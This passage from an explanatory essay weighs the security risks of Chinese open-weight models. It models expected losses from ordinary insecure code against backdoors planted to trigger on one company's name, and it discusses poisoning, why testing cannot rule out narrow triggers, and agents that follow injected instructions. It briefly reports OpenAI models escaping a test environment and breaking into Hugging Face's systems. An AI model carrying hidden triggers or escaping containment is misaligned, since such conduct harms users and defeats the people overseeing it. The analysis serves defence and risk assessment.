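| Chance of publication | 50% | 50% | 50% |
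| Chance that tests miss it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average cost | $500 | $500 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss | $500,000 | $1,125 | $1,125,000 |

The second and third columns of numbers cover the same 2.25 flaws and differ only in cost. A stranger has to discover a flaw and may find it on a website with nothing worth stealing, while the backdoor's author already knows which check is missing and can look for a valuable website that lacks it. In the last column, the chance of a break-in is therefore 50% instead of 1%, and the damage is $1 million instead of $50,000.

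With this trigger, a planted flaw must do about 444 times as much harm as an ordinary one for the two losses to be equal, since $(10{,}000 \times 0.4)/(10 \times 0.9) \approx 444$. If the trigger appeared in one use out of ten, a planted flaw would need to do only 4.4 times as much harm.

The table assumes that the backdoor exists. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, the expected loss in the last column falls to $11,250, and ordinary errors matter about 44 times as much.

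An attacker who studies an open-weight model's common mistakes can also raise the cost of ordinary errors. If studying them raises each flaw's chance of leading to a break-in from 1% to 5%, the loss from ordinary errors rises to $2.5 million.

The formula overestimates the total when many flaws lead to the same loss. Suppose the trigger is the company's own web address, which appears in all 10,000 requests. The model then plants about 2,250 flaws that reach published software, and multiplying by $500,000 gives more than $1 billion. But the attacker can steal the same customer records only once, so the loss is closer to the cost of a single break-in. If there is a 1% chance that the backdoor exists, a $1 million break-in adds about $10,000 to the expected loss, while a $100 million break-in adds $1 million, twice the loss from ordinary errors. A small online shop and a bank could therefore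 reasonably set different priorities given the same evidence.

### The public record on planted behaviour

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a major developer deliberately put a hidden harmful behaviour into a model it released. Booz Allen collected about 460,000 lines of code from the five models it tested and wrote, "We didn't see LLMs inserting backdoors in code." It is a useful source on this because it wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure, and a confirmed case would have helped its argument.

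According to Fox News, the computer scientist Olejnik objected that the test's prompts contained unnecessary political keywords, such as a statement that the user worked for the FBI, which a real agent would be unlikely to include. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is standard practice. Testing unusual prompts is a reasonable way to search for triggers, but it gives a poor estimate of how often real users would encounter one.

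Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer also found no evidence of country-specific backdoors in DeepSeek-R1. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model.

R1's political slant doesn't count as a confirmed case because China's rules openly require it. BadSeek and the models in the Kerkoporta experiment don't count either, since their creators altered other people's models and announced what they had done.

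How reassuring this record is depends on how likely a search would be to find a planted behaviour. If someone starts with a probability $p$ that a model contains one, and a search would find and confirm it with probability $d$, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the behaviour is obvious, such as deleting files during everyday tasks, $d$ might be 90% for a popular model, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the model leaves out a check only when it sees one company's name, $d$ might be 10%, and the probability falls only to about 9%. The record is therefore good evidence against crude, widespread sabotage by popular models, but weak evidence against narrow backdoors.

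Investigators could also find a planted flaw and record it as an ordinary mistake. Governments may know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report on Chinese models in November, and it has a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex contains evidence of a backdoor, so its existence shouldn't change their estimate much.

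### Ordinary precautions or hidden behaviour

In *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, an episode of the podcast AI Security Ops, consultants from Black Hills Information Security argue that unsafe files, unreliable download sources, the surrounding software and too much trust in the output are often bigger risks than hidden triggers. They still recommend designing the work so that a trigger could do only limited damage.

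Known attacks support this order of priorities. Silicon Sands News reports that in early 2024 a researcher at the security company JFrog found more than 100 models with malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. The best-known example gave someone at an outside address control of the user's machine.

The best argument for ordinary precautions is that they reduce harm whatever its cause. If the company's tests in the loss example missed 25% of flaws instead of 50%, its loss from ordinary errors would fall by $250,000. Its loss from planted flaws would also halve, as long as the tests caught both kinds equally well. A search for backdoors can reduce only the loss from planted flaws.

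Some policy analysts reply that nobody can prove a hidden behaviour is absent. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, concludes that no certificate can guarantee that even a medium-sized model is free of backdoors, citing research in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion weights.

If a hidden behaviour appears in a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a share of 0.1% and 3,000 prompts, that chance is about 5%. So even if a tester would recognise the behaviour at once, 3,000 clean results show only that it probably appears in less than 0.1% of similar prompts. The trigger in the loss example appeared in 0.1% of uses.

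Not all the analysts agree on this. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that running a model locally doesn't contain its risks. But Remler's later Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, describes the presence of backdoors as measurable and proposes testing standards under which a model that passes would count as safe. It is useful to test how a model responds to the triggers that testers think of. Given the arithmetic above, though, Fedasiuk is right that a pass can't guarantee safety.

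Fedasiuk's evidence that the problem already exists is weaker. It includes a Protect AI scan that had flagged 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Silicon Sands News points out that such flags are warnings to investigate, not confirmed attacks, and that the scan flagged fewer than 4% of the 1.41 million repositories it covered. Such scanners mainly look for files that are unsafe to load, so the figure is better evidence that files need checking than that the weights themselves are dangerous.

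The practitioners' approach also has a gap. A sandbox can contain an agent but not code that a company means to publish, and tests often don't reveal missing checks. Remler adds that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. The contractor had no control over the start-up's precautions and may not know that a model wrote the code.

One of Remler's most concrete concerns is that agents may follow malicious instructions, which requires no hidden behaviour. US government tests in 2025 found that agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to do this as comparable American agents. An attacker could exploit that weakness without changing the weights, for example through a document that an offline agent reads. The weakness belongs with ordinary errors in the loss model, and limiting the agent's permissions would reduce the damage.

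### Dependence on a supplier

Policy analysts also worry that widespread use of Chinese models gives China leverage, even if the models work perfectly. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report compares the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

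According to the joint report, models could be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products, and replacing one can take months. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. Licence terms can also become stricter. Remler notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

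The comparison with Huawei is weaker for someone who runs a model offline. A telephone network needs spare parts and repairs, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. Users of hosted models can be more exposed to losing access. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models worldwide for 18 days, because it couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough. A company running downloaded weights could have kept working.

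Offline users still depend on the developer for better versions. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to Silicon Sands News. If China imposed them, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models. A company can gauge its dependence on a model by moving one real task to another model and recording how long this takes. The work includes rewriting prompts, reconnecting tools and repeating tests, so switching can take a long time even if the weights were free.

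### What a ban would change

Like Booz Allen, the House committees want a partial ban. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and introducing an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Fedasiuk and Remler oppose an outright ban, partly because people can already get the weights from many places and no government can recall the copies.

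A ban would also remove some useful tools. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an attack in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

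It can also be hard to tell which products a ban would cover. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a product came from and the behaviour it inherited from them. But as with R1's distilled versions, a derived model may not inherit the original's censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model generated the claim that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model derived from it generated the opposite claim.

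In the loss example, switching to a more trusted developer could remove the loss from planted flaws, but most of the $500,000 loss from ordinary errors would remain, because the leading American models also wrote mostly insecure code in Wu and colleagues' tests. A weapons manufacturer might still find the switch worthwhile, since a single break-in could cost it far more than all its ordinary flaws. A small online shop would probably gain more by spending the same money on testing its login page.
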